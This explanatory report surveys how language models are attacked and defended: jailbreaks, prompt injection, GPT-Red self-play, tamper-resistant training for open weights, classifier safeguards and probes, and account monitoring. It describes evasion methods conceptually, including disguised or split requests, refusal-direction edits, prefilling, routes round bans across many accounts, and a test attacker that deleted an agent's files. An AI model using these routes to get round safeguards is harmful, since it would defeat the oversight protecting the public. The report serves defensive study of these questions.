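If attacks take little computing, a company might hope to raise the amount needed by spending more on training. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) measured how much extra computing helps attackers and defenders in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. Most of their targets were classifiers, models that sort text into categories such as spam and ordinary email, and the largest had almost 12 billion parameters. The attacker used GCG or a similar method to add a short string of tokens to each text so that the classifier would mislabel it.

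The researchers defended the classifier with adversarial training. They attacked it, added the altered texts to its training data with the correct labels, retrained it and repeated the process. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack success rate from over 90% to below 20%.

Howe and colleagues then estimated how much computing the attacker would need to keep succeeding 2% of the time as the defender trained longer. Their trend lines have this form:

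attack computing = c × (training computing)^s

For every model size studied, s was below 1, so doubling the defender's compute less than doubled the compute the attacker needed. If s were 0.5, for instance, the defender would have to use four times as much compute to double the attacker's.

Larger models partly offset the defender's disadvantage, because attacking them took more compute for a given amount of adversarial training. If that trend continued, attacking a sufficiently large model would eventually take more compute than defending it. Without adversarial training, larger classifiers were not reliably harder to fool, and on the spam task a model with 6.7 billion parameters did worse than one with 124 million.

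*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) similarly found that, among small Qwen2.5 chat models, the benefit of a larger model varied between attacks. It measures robustness by how much compute an attacker needs. This is a useful addition to the attack success rate, since a 50% rate that costs $1 to achieve is more worrying than one that costs $1,000.

The trend lines may make the defender's position look worse than it is. In the tests by Howe and colleagues, the attacker ran a new search for every text, while the defender trained only once. Even if each doubling of training compute raises the compute needed for an attack by only 40%, that increase applies to every later attack. An attacker who trains a model to generate attacks reduces this advantage, because they also spend most of their compute once and can reuse the model.

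There are other reasons not to apply the result directly to today's chat models. The attacker had the target's full weights, and the study covered one kind of defence, though companies typically combine several. Howe and colleagues did test Qwen2.5 chat models with up to 14 billion parameters on harmful requests, but only as a small part of the study. The larger ones resisted better, probably because they had been through safety training.

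### Longer reasoning as a defence

A company can also spend more on each answer from a reasoning model by letting it reason for longer. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested this on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, which are from 2024 and now obsolete. On tasks with a clear right answer, such as an arithmetic problem with a misleading instruction inserted into it, the attack success rate usually fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened in most tests with instructions hidden in web pages.

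For harmful requests, longer reasoning by the target model helped against a fixed set of 35 known jailbreaks, but there was little evidence that it helped against an attacker model that could adapt. The attacker, a smaller reasoning model running a loop like PAIR's, had up to 25 attempts per request and consistently succeeded within a few, however long the target reasoned.

Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the judge and the target's rules. The attacker often removed the harmful purpose from a request and asked for general information on the subject. The target could answer without breaking its rules, while the judge compared the answer with the original request and counted the attack as a success. This explanation is plausible, but even if it is correct, the answers are just as useful to the attacker. As with divided tasks, the request no longer contains the harmful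 purpose, so more reasoning can't reveal it.

Forty human red-teamers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, between 15.6 and 16.8 at the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest. Doubling the number of attempts roughly doubles the work for a person, but an automated attack at one cent per attempt would cost only about 12 cents more per success.

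Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found a similar pattern in 12 open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of injected instructions when limited to 100 reasoning tokens and about 75% when limited to 16,000. Longer reasoning made almost no difference to how often models refused harmful requests, and Qwen3-8B refused about 70% at every length.

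That improvement against injection required up to 160 times as many reasoning tokens. A company that raised the reasoning budget for everyone would also pay for extra tokens on requests from honest users. The cost is easier to justify where longer reasoning also improves ordinary answers, as Zaremba and colleagues say it does.

Longer reasoning can also create a new risk if users can read it, because the reasoning may contain harmful material even when the final answer is a refusal. Wu and colleagues explain this with a simple formula. If each reasoning token has a probability p of revealing something harmful, the chance that at least one of L tokens does so is:

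1 − (1 − p)^L

If p is one in 10,000, the chance is about 1% after 100 tokens and 80% after 16,000. Real tokens aren't independent, but the measured results followed the same trend. When Wu and colleagues judged the reasoning instead of the final answer, one 14B model's robustness to injection fell from about 90% to below 20% as its token budget grew. On harmful requests, the models' robustness fell by 20% to 40%.

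How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. A model does no damage by repeating an injected instruction in its reasoning if it then ignores the instruction, but if the reasoning contains a secret key or dangerous instructions, the attacker may already have everything they wanted. Hiding the reasoning removes most of the risk, although Wu and colleagues point out that some models use tools while they reason and that attackers may trick a model into revealing hidden reasoning.

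An attacker may also be able to prevent the long reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues found a "Think Less" prompt that made the models reason less, and o1-mini was much more vulnerable to it than o1-preview. The company can at least watch for answers produced with unusually little reasoning.

### The same attackers, working for the defender

Cheap small attackers also help companies that test their own models, in some ways more than they help outsiders. Such a company, like OpenAI with GPT-Red, pays only what it costs to run the target, while querying the target is usually an outsider's largest expense. The company doesn't risk having its account closed after thousands of failed attempts. It also has the target's weights, so it can train an attacker with methods that outsiders can't use on a closed model.

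Cheaper attackers also let companies test more often. Lanyado and Cohen cite a forecast by Gartner, a market research firm, that an average company among the world's 500 largest will run more than 150,000 agents by 2028. Scanning that many agents once would cost about $100,000 with a frontier model and $1,500 with AgentBreaker. At the lower price, a company could repeat the scan whenever it changed its agents.

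Somebody still has to review the results and fix the weaknesses, and the tests themselves can do damage. In an early trial, one of Lanyado and Cohen's attackers deleted the test agent's files. The researchers then limited it to harmless demonstrations.

Tuned open-weight models may reduce other defensive costs. NVIDIA reports that a system built by the security company CrowdStrike to detect intrusions into computer networks was 13% more accurate than the best proprietary frontier model tested, at 97% lower cost. CrowdStrike ran that evaluation internally, and a result on intrusion detection is only indirect evidence about defending language models.

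The defender's main disadvantage is having to find a weakness before an attacker does, and cheap tests that all use the same few approaches may miss it. But a company that hosts its own model can fix a newly discovered weakness for every user at once.

### Evidence of real use

Low costs make these attacks practical, but criminals may have easier options. *IOA State of AI H2 2026* (2026), a briefing by the security consultancy IOActive, describes logs that OALABS researchers recovered in June 2026 from one operator who targeted at least 14 companies. In more than 1,000 logged sessions with AI agents, the models raised a policy violation only about ten times.

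The case is evidence that real attackers use AI agents against companies, but not that they use small models to jailbreak larger ones. If the models objected in no more than about 1% of sessions, this operator probably had little reason to pay for a specialised attacker model. Objections may have been rare because the requests looked like authorised security testing, or because the operator had found a way around refusals before the recorded sessions began.

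An attacker would normally try a plain request or an unlocked open-weight model first, since both are cheaper than training an attacker model. If some attackers do use small models, the target's owner would find it hard to tell, because the owner sees only the prompts, and a person could have written them.

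## Can the large model be trained to resist?

A company that can't tell whether a person or a small model wrote a prompt needs a large model that resists attacks from both. The obvious approach is to train the large model on attacks until they stop working. Researchers have published many defences of this and other kinds, and often report attack success rates close to zero, but a low rate means little if the test was easy.

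### What a fair test requires

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. A defender has to settle on a design first, and an adaptive attacker then studies that design to look for a way around it. Most of the original tests instead used a fixed list of old attacks, or a general method such as GCG without adjusting it to the defence.

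| Kind of defence | Number tested | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions that tell the model what to obey | 3 | Above 95% on all three |
| Training on examples of attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Separate filters that flag suspicious text | 4 | Above 90% on three, 71% on the other |
| Hidden checks that the attacker isn't meant to know about | 2 | 95% on one, over 80% on the other by a different measure |

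Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two of the defences that add instructions, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against Meta-SecAlign, which Meta trained to ignore injected instructions, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. Each defence was tested on roughly its own original tasks, so the rates can't be used to rank the defences.

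An automated search without information about MELON, one of the hidden checks, succeeded 76% of the time, and one given MELON's design succeeded 95% of the time. Knowing the defence helped, but most of the success came from searching hard.

Nasr and colleagues argue that a fair test should give the attacker full knowledge of the defence, ample computing power and a free choice of method. It should also include human attackers. More than 500 people took part in their online competition, and on a selected set of scenarios they collectively succeeded every time, compared with 69% for the automated search. This combined result doesn't show that one expert would beat the software. People also need to check successful attacks by hand, because an attacker can learn to fool the automated judge. Passing such a test still doesn't prove that a defence is secure.

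By design, this standard does not account for the cost of an attack. A defence that makes attacks a thousand times more expensive could score as badly as no defence if the attacker can still afford them, even though it could stop many attackers with smaller budgets.

### Why a list of old attacks is poor training material

Adversarial training, which Howe and colleagues used on classifiers, means training a model on attacks paired with the right responses. Ideally, it would find the weights that minimise this quantity:

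average over all tasks of (the largest loss that any allowed attack can cause)

The loss is high when the model does what the attacker wants. Finding the worst attack for every task is hard, and the worst attack changes whenever the model does. Developers often use a list of known attacks instead, so training covers only those attacks rather than every allowed one.

The loss on the list can then fall to zero while the loss on other attacks hardly changes. Suppose there are 20 ways to disguise an instruction and the list covers five of them. A model that learns to recognise only those five has overfitted. It will get a perfect score on a test drawn from the same list, but an attacker needs only one of the other 15. In most uses of machine learning, such a model is still valuable because most future cases resemble past ones, but an attacker deliberately looks for cases that don't.

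The three training-based defences in the retest seem to have failed because the automatically generated attacks used in training were too weak or too similar for the resistance to carry over to new ones. Nasr and colleagues note that in image recognition, adversarial training gave meaningful protection only if the search for new attacks continued throughout training. Even then, it protected only against the kinds of attack that the search covered. Training on one kind of attack may even leave a model more vulnerable to another, as Slingshot's results on Meta-SecAlign suggested.

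### Self-play between an attacker and its targets

OpenAI continued the search throughout training, and on a very large scale. *GPT-Red* describes an attacker model and a group of defender models that learn at the same time, an arrangement known as self-play. Most of the training concerns prompt injection. Each round works roughly like this:

1. The software picks an ordinary task, one of the defenders and a harmful goal, such as leaking a password. It also picks a piece of text that an outsider could plausibly control, such as an email or a search result.
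2. The attacker writes an injection into that text, tries it on the defender, revises it and eventually submits a final version.
3. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, for example by changing something that an outsider couldn't reach. A rejected attack earns no reward.
4. The defender does its task with the injection in place.
5. The attacker earns a reward if it achieved its goal. The defender earns one if it ignored the injection and finished the task. Both then learn from the outcome.

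The validity checks keep the attacker from earning rewards by cheating. For jailbreaks, they also reject requests that already contain the forbidden material and only ask for something like a translation, since the answer would give the attacker no new information.

The defender has to finish its task because otherwise it could avoid every injection by refusing to read email. If it ignores the injection but gets the task wrong, neither side earns the full reward.

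During self-play, the attacker's success rate fell when the defender learned to resist its current approach, then recovered when the attacker found another. Simple attacks appeared early and more complicated ones later. The defender's gradual improvement probably helps the attacker too, since the attacker starts against a beatable target.

### Why there are several defenders

In early trials with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, as the attackers trained by Bullwinkel and colleagues did. When this happens, the defender trains only against that class.

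When defenders are each robust to different attacks, no single approach works on all of them, so the attacker does better by first finding out what the current defender is vulnerable to. To check that this was happening, OpenAI trained an attacker against nine defenders with fixed weights, then took the attacks that had worked on each defender and tried them on the other eight. Many did not transfer, so the attacker was apparently tailoring its attacks to each defender.

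A separate experiment tested whether the attacker needs to learn. OpenAI trained a smaller GPT-5 model against three kinds of attacker: one with fixed weights, one with fixed weights that could also try out its attacks first, and one that learned through self-play. The defender improved fastest and ended up most robust when trained against the self-play attacker. An attacker trained alone against an unchanging defender was good against that defender but worse against others.

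OpenAI started GPT-Red from the weights of GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and used about as much compute to train it as it used for the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. An outsider training a small attacker uses a tiny fraction of that.

### How well GPT-5.6 resisted

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on a recreation of a public 2025 prompt injection challenge in which people had attacked GPT-5.1. According to the company's announcement, GPT-Red succeeded on 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human attackers. Some of that gap exists because GPT-Red could test its attacks on the target before submitting them. GPT-5.5 did only about as well as the people when it had to submit an attack without testing it.

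OpenAI then used GPT-Red's injections to train GPT-5.6, and tested the result in several ways:

| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red attacks it in the recreated challenge | Average ASR below 4% |
| Attacks, datasets and a whole domain left out of training | Resisted from just over 50% to 89% |
| Human attacks from the 2025 challenge, replayed | Resisted all of them |
| GPT-Red's direct injections, written into the chat (GPT-5.6 Sol only) | Failed on 0.05% |

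The replayed human attacks are a fixed list, so by the standard of Nasr and colleagues they are the weakest evidence here. The material left out of training is a better test of whether the model learned something general. OpenAI sorted one set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also held out one dataset from each area of use, and all of the coding tasks in which an agent works with files and software tools. The model still failed in nearly half of the cases in the worst group. However, many of these attacks had been chosen because they worked, and scoring errors prevent any model from reaching 100% on some tests.

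The figure of less than 4% is an average over single attempts, and a persistent attacker can make many. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports average success rates for indirect injection, where the attack arrives in outside text, of 3.77% against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. If attempts were independent and every scenario equally hard, an attacker who made ten attempts on Sol would have about a 32% chance of succeeding at least once. The true chance could be quite different, since some scenarios are surely harder than others and GPT-Red learns from its failures.

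OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 kept its ordinary abilities and did not become more likely to refuse legitimate requests. This matters because a developer can always make a model harder to attack by making it less capable or having it refuse more.

### A small attacker that moved second

All of these results come from the company that built the model, and most of them used an attacker that the model had trained against. GPT-Red trained against models up to GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6 then trained on GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-Red could adjust its prompts during the tests, but it had not trained against GPT-5.6.

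Yin and colleagues reversed the order by training a 4B attacker against GPT-5.6 models that OpenAI had already finished training. With a single attempt, the attacker succeeded in 69.6% of cases on Luna and 18.3% on Terra. OpenAI's averages for both models are around 3%, with Luna scoring slightly better.

The numbers aren't directly comparable because the scenarios differ and the models may have run with different settings. But the scenarios alone are unlikely to explain a difference this large. More likely, GPT-5.6 learned to resist the kinds of attack GPT-Red produces, and a new attacker with time to practise found others. GPT-5.6 seems to have learned from a large collection of GPT-Red's attacks, so it could have overfitted to them, although they were far more varied than the attacks earlier defences used.

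The results also provide little evidence about jailbreaks, the main use of small attackers. *GPT-Red* acknowledges that the attacker had less training on jailbreaks, multi-turn conversations and images. Injection may also be easier to train against, because the model can learn a general rule not to follow instructions in text from a web page, whatever they ask for. There is no such rule for jailbreaks, where the request comes from the user and the model has to decide whether it is harmful.

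### Later models

Robustness has kept improving on OpenAI's own tests. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that resistance to indirect injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79% per attempt, and that resistance to direct injection reached 99.99%. If attempts are again assumed to be independent, an attacker with ten tries at an indirect injection would succeed about 2% of the time, and one with a hundred tries about 19%.

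The system card has somewhat better evidence on jailbreaks than *GPT-Red* does. Half of the prompts in its fixed tests came from an attacker whose output OpenAI had not used for training. In another test, the attackers adapted over several turns, and they were also new to the model and quite different from the ones in its training. Astra passed only if it gave no harmful help in any of n attempts, which is the right standard for a persistent attacker. It did better than earlier models on both tests, without outside filters. However, OpenAI chose the attackers. It had also trained Astra with new robustness methods in the meantime, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from GPT-Red's approach.

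The smaller GPT-6 models that followed are less robust than Astra. *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, a Chinese news article by 鲍, reports that GPT-6 Sol resists 97.13% of indirect injections and GPT-6 Luna 95.80%. GPT-5.6 Luna's failure rate of 2.94% implies resistance of 97.06%, so the newer Luna may be slightly worse, unless the test became harder between the two releases. An outside attacker from Yin and colleagues also succeeded against it in nearly half of cases within ten attempts. None of these models is from the newest generation, since OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared in November.

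### When anyone can alter the target

A company that hosts its model can add filters around it and retrain it after a new attack appears. With open weights, the protection has to be part of the model and survive deliberate attempts to remove it. Casper and colleagues compare two ways to do this. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it, or use tamper-resistant training, which is meant to make an existing model's safeguards hard to undo.

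| | Filtering the training data | Tamper-resistant training |
|---|---|---|
| When it happens | Before or during the main training | Afterwards |
| What an attacker has to do | Teach the model the missing knowledge | Recover knowledge that the model may still have |
| Measured durability | Thousands of steps of harmful training in some studies | Several hundred steps at most in outside tests |
| Side effects | Loses harmless documents too | Often reduces general knowledge and fluency |
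| Main gap | The attacker can supply the information in the prompt | Attacks of a kind that the training did not include |

Designers of tamper-resistant methods often report that their models withstand harmful training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but the safeguards fail much sooner when other researchers attack the same kinds of model. Nasr and colleagues found a similar gap between the designers' tests and their own.

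Filtering looks more durable because knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it. It can also take fairly little computing. Casper and colleagues cite work by O'Brien and colleagues in which filtering used less than 1% as much computing as the training that followed, but it also threw out many harmless documents. If the filter misses something, the developer may find out only at the end of a long training run and may have to start again.

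Filtering also works better for some dangers than for others. It has substantially reduced models' knowledge of biological threats, and it seems to work best when developers remove material from an entire field of science. It does much less to prevent toxic language or to make a model refuse, because these depend more on simple tendencies than on specialised knowledge. Hacking is difficult to filter because attacking a network takes much the same knowledge as defending one. Results are mixed even for biology, as OpenAI researchers found that one form of filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, the company's open-weight model.

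O'Brien and colleagues found that a model trained without material on biological threats could still answer questions about them when the prompt included a relevant textbook or paper. An expert would know which documents to supply, but it is less clear whether a novice, or the model itself with a search tool, could find them. Attackers might also supply the missing knowledge by training the model on a stronger model's harmless answers, as Kaunismaa and colleagues did for chemistry.

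Even thousands of training steps are not much of an obstacle. Casper and colleagues estimate that such an attack may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable training data may be harder, but nobody yet knows how much that slows attackers down.

### Attacks that need no training

Tamper-resistant methods are mostly designed to stop attackers who retrain the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tests two attacks that involve no retraining. One edits the weights to remove the model's refusal direction, and the other is prefilling.

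They tested two defences in detail. TAR simulates harmful retraining during training and teaches the model to keep refusing afterwards. SEAM arranges the weights so that harmful retraining damages the model's general abilities. Both defend against retraining, so neither is designed to stop someone who only wants to extract what the model already knows.

With the defences in place and no attack, the success rate of harmful requests was mostly below 10%. The simple attacks raised it to between 16% and 96%, depending on the defence, the model and the test set. For the weight edit, a request counted as a success if any of up to 96 versions of the edit worked. This rule would be generous to the attacker if the model were hosted, but someone who holds the weights can try every version unnoticed, and a much smaller search was often nearly as effective. The models were small, with at most 8 billion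 parameters.

Kuo and colleagues also tried adversarial training, simulating the weight edit while the model learned. Adding this to existing defences cut the attacks' success rates by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. On one small model with no other defence, the training raised refusals of harmless requests from zero to 11%. No combination of defences they tested brought success rates down to the level of an unattacked model.

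Kuo and colleagues conclude that robust open-weight models will need to lack harmful knowledge, because attackers can recover knowledge that a defence only suppresses. This would also apply to steering by small models. The small models remove the target's refusals, but the knowledge comes from the target, so an attacker would gain little by steering one that had never learned the dangerous material. However, they did not test filtered models, and their evidence shows that suppression is weak more clearly than it shows that filtering works.

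Developers rarely publish tests of whether their own models can resist harmful retraining. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues could find published results of harmful retraining before release for only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss.

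## Do filters, monitoring and access limits hold?

The main protection a company can add around a model it hosts is a classifier safeguard, a separate and usually smaller model that checks users' messages and the large model's replies and blocks anything that looks harmful. Companies also watch accounts for suspicious patterns, restrict who can use the riskiest abilities and patch weaknesses as people report them.

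With a classifier in place, an attacker has to get a harmful answer from the target and then get that answer past the classifier. Suppose a prompt works on the target half the time and the classifier misses 2% of harmful answers. If these failures were independent, the attack would succeed 1% of the time. They probably aren't, since wording that hides a request's purpose from the target may also hide it from the classifier. The attacker also gets less feedback than in an ordinary PAIR search, because a blocked request may reveal only that it was blocked.

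Defenders can use a cheap small model to check the answers of a much larger one, because recognising a harmful answer is easier than writing one.

### Separate checks on the prompt and the answer

Anthropic published the best-documented system of this kind in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., January 2025). The researchers start with a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content to allow and to block. A language model without safety tuning writes example requests and answers for each category. Software then translates the examples, rewords them and applies known jailbreaks, and an automated attacker adds more. The researchers use this data to train one classifier that reads the user's prompt and another that reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it at any token.

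People often quote the paper's main figures together, but they describe two different systems:

| | Prototype | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers built from | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model |
| Test | Over 3,000 hours of human red-teaming | Automated jailbreak attempts |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | Success rate cut from 86% to under 5% |
| Refusals | About 44% of traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |
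| Added compute | Not the aim of the design | 23.7% |

The prototype withstood human red-teamers but refused far too many requests to be usable. The later version was practical, but human red-teamers had not attacked it, and automated tests tend to make a defence look stronger than it is.

A universal jailbreak works on nearly all harmful requests in a subject. In the human test, a jailbreak had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. Anthropic invited 405 people, offering up to $15,000 for a success, and about 183 took an active part. None of the jailbreaks in their 113 reports got answers to all ten questions. Many of the better ones took advantage of the grading, either by rewording a question until it was nearly harmless or by getting a very long answer that happened to mention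 the right things.

Focusing on universal jailbreaks makes sense if the harm requires many steps. Sharma and colleagues assume, based on their best red-teamer's results, that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting detailed answers for all steps of a ten-step process is then 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. This is only an illustration, because real steps differ in difficulty and an attacker can ask again or look elsewhere for missing answers.

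When the researchers replayed a sample of the red-teamers' prompts, the safety-tuned model alone gave a harmful answer to about 14%. Adding the prompt classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the answer classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. They also found that larger classifiers were more robust, so a defender who chooses a small one gives up some robustness.

### Checking the whole exchange

Further testing exposed a weakness in checking prompts and answers separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who scattered a harmful request through harmless text, or had the model write its answer in disguised terms that made sense only next to the prompt. Neither the prompt nor the answer looked dangerous on its own.

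These disguises make the model's answers less accurate. On a difficult science exam, two attacks of this general kind cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3% with the first and 49% with the second. Nikolić and colleagues call the proportional loss of accuracy the jailbreak tax, which was 56% for the first attack and 34% for the second. The variation worried the Anthropic researchers because it suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

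Their solution was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt that produced it. It caught more but needed 50% more computation than the two older checkers. They made up for this with a cascade, in which a cheap classifier reads everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a better one. The first stage can be oversensitive, because a false alarm there only leads to a second look. If the first classifier costs a third as much as the second and passes on 10% of traffic, the total cost is:

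1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43 of the cost of running the second classifier on everything

The last step replaced the first classifier with a probe, a very simple program that reads the large model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing each token. For each token, the probe calculates:

estimated chance of harm = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w is a list of weights learned from examples, b is a constant, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The large model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds only a weighted sum. The researchers estimate that a probe on a 27B model takes about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4B classifier takes about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

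The probe has to score an answer before it is finished, but its training labels describe whole conversations. If two conversations begin identically and only one becomes harmful, ordinary training would push the probe to give their shared opening a 50% chance of harm. Cunningham and colleagues instead give most weight to the points where the probe's harm score is highest, so that it can score the opening as harmless and raise the score when harmful content appears. They also average its scores over 16 tokens during training, so that one odd word doesn't get an answer flagged.

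The probe and the separate classifier tend to make different mistakes, and combining them worked better than combining two classifiers. This may be because the classifier uses the text, while the probe uses the model's internal activity. An attacker whose wording misleads the classifier still has to avoid the activity that the probe associates with harmful answers.

The finished system protected Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system used a weighted average of the probe and classifier scores to determine whether to block.

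| System | Compute, relative to the first row | Red-team attempts | High-risk breaks | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of prompt and answer | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Check of the whole exchange | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a better one | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

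Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk break, meaning a jailbreak that got the system to answer at least six of eight dangerous questions in at least half the detail of an unprotected model. Finding it took 30 hours. No jailbreak got the system to answer all eight questions.

The new filters clearly save compute, using only 3.5% as much as the older filters. If the older filters added about 24% to the compute needed to run the model they protect, as the 2025 version did, the new ones would add less than 1%.

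The gain in robustness is less certain because there were so few breaks. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 breaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The difference between the last two rows could easily be luck. The researchers also changed some of the questions and rewards along the way.

Red-teaming results also depend on who does the testing. No one in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak of the third system, but experts outside the programme found one with substantial effort and automated tools.

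Cunningham and colleagues contrast their 0.05% refusal rate with the 2025 paper's 0.38%, but their rebuilt version of the old design refused only 0.073% of requests. Their rate of one refusal in 2,000 requests is low for the public as a whole, but refusals probably fall more heavily on scientists, since the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

### What the UK AI Security Institute found

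In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, used an automated method to find universal jailbreaks of two leading classifier systems deployed by Anthropic and OpenAI. It announced the method in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*.

UK AISI doubts that better classifiers alone will stop attacks of this kind. It recommends "batch-level" monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many requests, and several layers of defence, so that a single failure doesn't let an attack succeed. Both companies have since added specific countermeasures. The attack took months of research to build, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. Most casual attackers therefore couldn't build it for now, but a well-funded group could.

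### Why it helps to look at many requests together

An automated search usually fails many times before it succeeds. Account monitoring can detect the attack from these repeated failures, while a filter that checks one request at a time keeps no record of them.

Suppose the filter wrongly flags 0.05% of an ordinary user's requests, and the company reviews any account with five flags in its last 100 requests. If the flags are independent, the chance that a given batch of 100 ordinary requests triggers a review is about one in 400 million. An attacker who gets flagged on nearly every attempt triggers one almost immediately. But if a chemist's legitimate work sets off the filter 5% of the time, more than half of the chemist's batches would also trigger a review. The company needs a way to recognise such users, or it will keep suspending legitimate users.

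The threat of losing the account also limits how long an attacker can search. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and each failed attempt has a 5% chance of ending the account. On any attempt, the attacker succeeds with probability 0.01 and loses the account with probability 0.99 × 0.05, or 0.0495. Otherwise they can try again. The chance of succeeding before losing the account is:

0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.0495) ≈ 17%

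Without the threat of a ban, the same attacker would almost certainly succeed in the end. The numbers are invented, but they make it possible to compare the ways around a ban:

| Situation | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| One account | 17% |
| Four accounts, one after another | 52% |
| Ten accounts | 84% |
| One account, with an attack that practice elsewhere has raised to 20% per attempt | 83% |
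| One account, with a 50% chance of a ban after each failure | 2% |

At the original rates, an attacker would use up about six accounts per success. That hardly matters if a new account costs a dollar, but accounts may be the attack's largest expense if each one needs a different person's verified identity.

Attackers who practice elsewhere weaken bans just as much, because the company can't see their failed attempts. But this practice doesn't always carry over to the real target, as Slingshot's failure against GPT-5 Nano showed.

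As with divided tasks, account monitoring works only if the company keeps a record and can tell which requests belong together. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that users of Claude Fable 5 have to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. When a business resells access to a model, thousands of customers may share one account. OpenAI lets these businesses attach an identifier to each customer's requests, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off everyone else. The identifier is optional, and its reliability depends on how well the business checks its customers.

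### Rate limits

A rate limit caps how many requests an account can send in a given time. The evidence that rate limits help is indirect, based on how many queries attacks need. UK AISI's searches took about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's system and 800,000 against OpenAI's. At a limit of 1,000 queries a day, one account would need nearly two years for the shorter search, but 660 accounts could finish it in a day. The limit's effectiveness therefore depends on how hard it is to open many accounts.

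Bans would probably have ended the search sooner, but the accounts in UK AISI's test of OpenAI's system were exempt from them. The institute says that repeated flags would likely get a standard account banned. Even if just one query in 1,000 led to a ban, 660,000 queries would use up about 660 accounts.

Rate limits do much less against PAIR or an attacker model that has already been trained, because these need so few queries that any limit low enough to stop them would also block ordinary use. Limits could still slow training that has to query the target model. At 1,000 queries a day, a run of 10,000 would take ten days. An honest business with a large workload would face the same delay unless the provider verified its identity and raised its limit.

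### Identity checks and trusted access

Identity checks make new accounts more expensive and let a company apply different rules to different users. The largest developers now reserve some abilities for people they have vetted. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has extra filters for biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser filters and is open only to vetted people and organisations.

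OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports that, under ordinary safeguards, the model completed 2.4% of requests to build a proof-of-concept exploit, a demonstration that a software flaw is dangerous. It completed 92% for users in Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for vetted security workers. The requests were meant to be useful defensive tasks, so the gap also shows how much help an honest security researcher loses without approval. Daybreak Blue is still fairly restrictive, and Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced cyber requests under it.

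Verified accounts become valuable to steal. OpenAI lists compromised trusted identities among the threats it plans for, requires individual members of Daybreak Blue to use stronger account security, and keeps monitoring them after approval. These precautions are sensible, but the company has not published a test of how often impostors still gain access.

Providers can take less drastic measures with unverified users. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a stricter setting for accounts that look risky, in which the model refuses a wider range of cyber requests and the monitors read more of the account's history. A wrongly suspected user keeps the account but loses some help. The model also becomes harder to attack as an attacker's failed attempts add up, which should make a long search less useful.

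### Rapid patching

Developers can patch a classifier quickly by adding a rule or training it on examples of a new kind of attack, without retraining the large model. Finding the weakness is harder. Anthropic has opened a bounty programme for reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, and OpenAI has a team on call at all hours to deal with new jailbreaks.

There is some evidence that patches last. OpenAI tested Astra, with its safeguards in place, against previously reported cyber jailbreaks and systematic variations of established attacks. None produced a working exploit in the benchmark tests. Searches for new methods found more jailbreaks that got the model to help build exploits, and OpenAI patched those too. One measured part of this testing used an estimated 200,000 hours of processor time. The searchers could read the model's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules, so an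 outsider would probably need more effort to find the same weaknesses.

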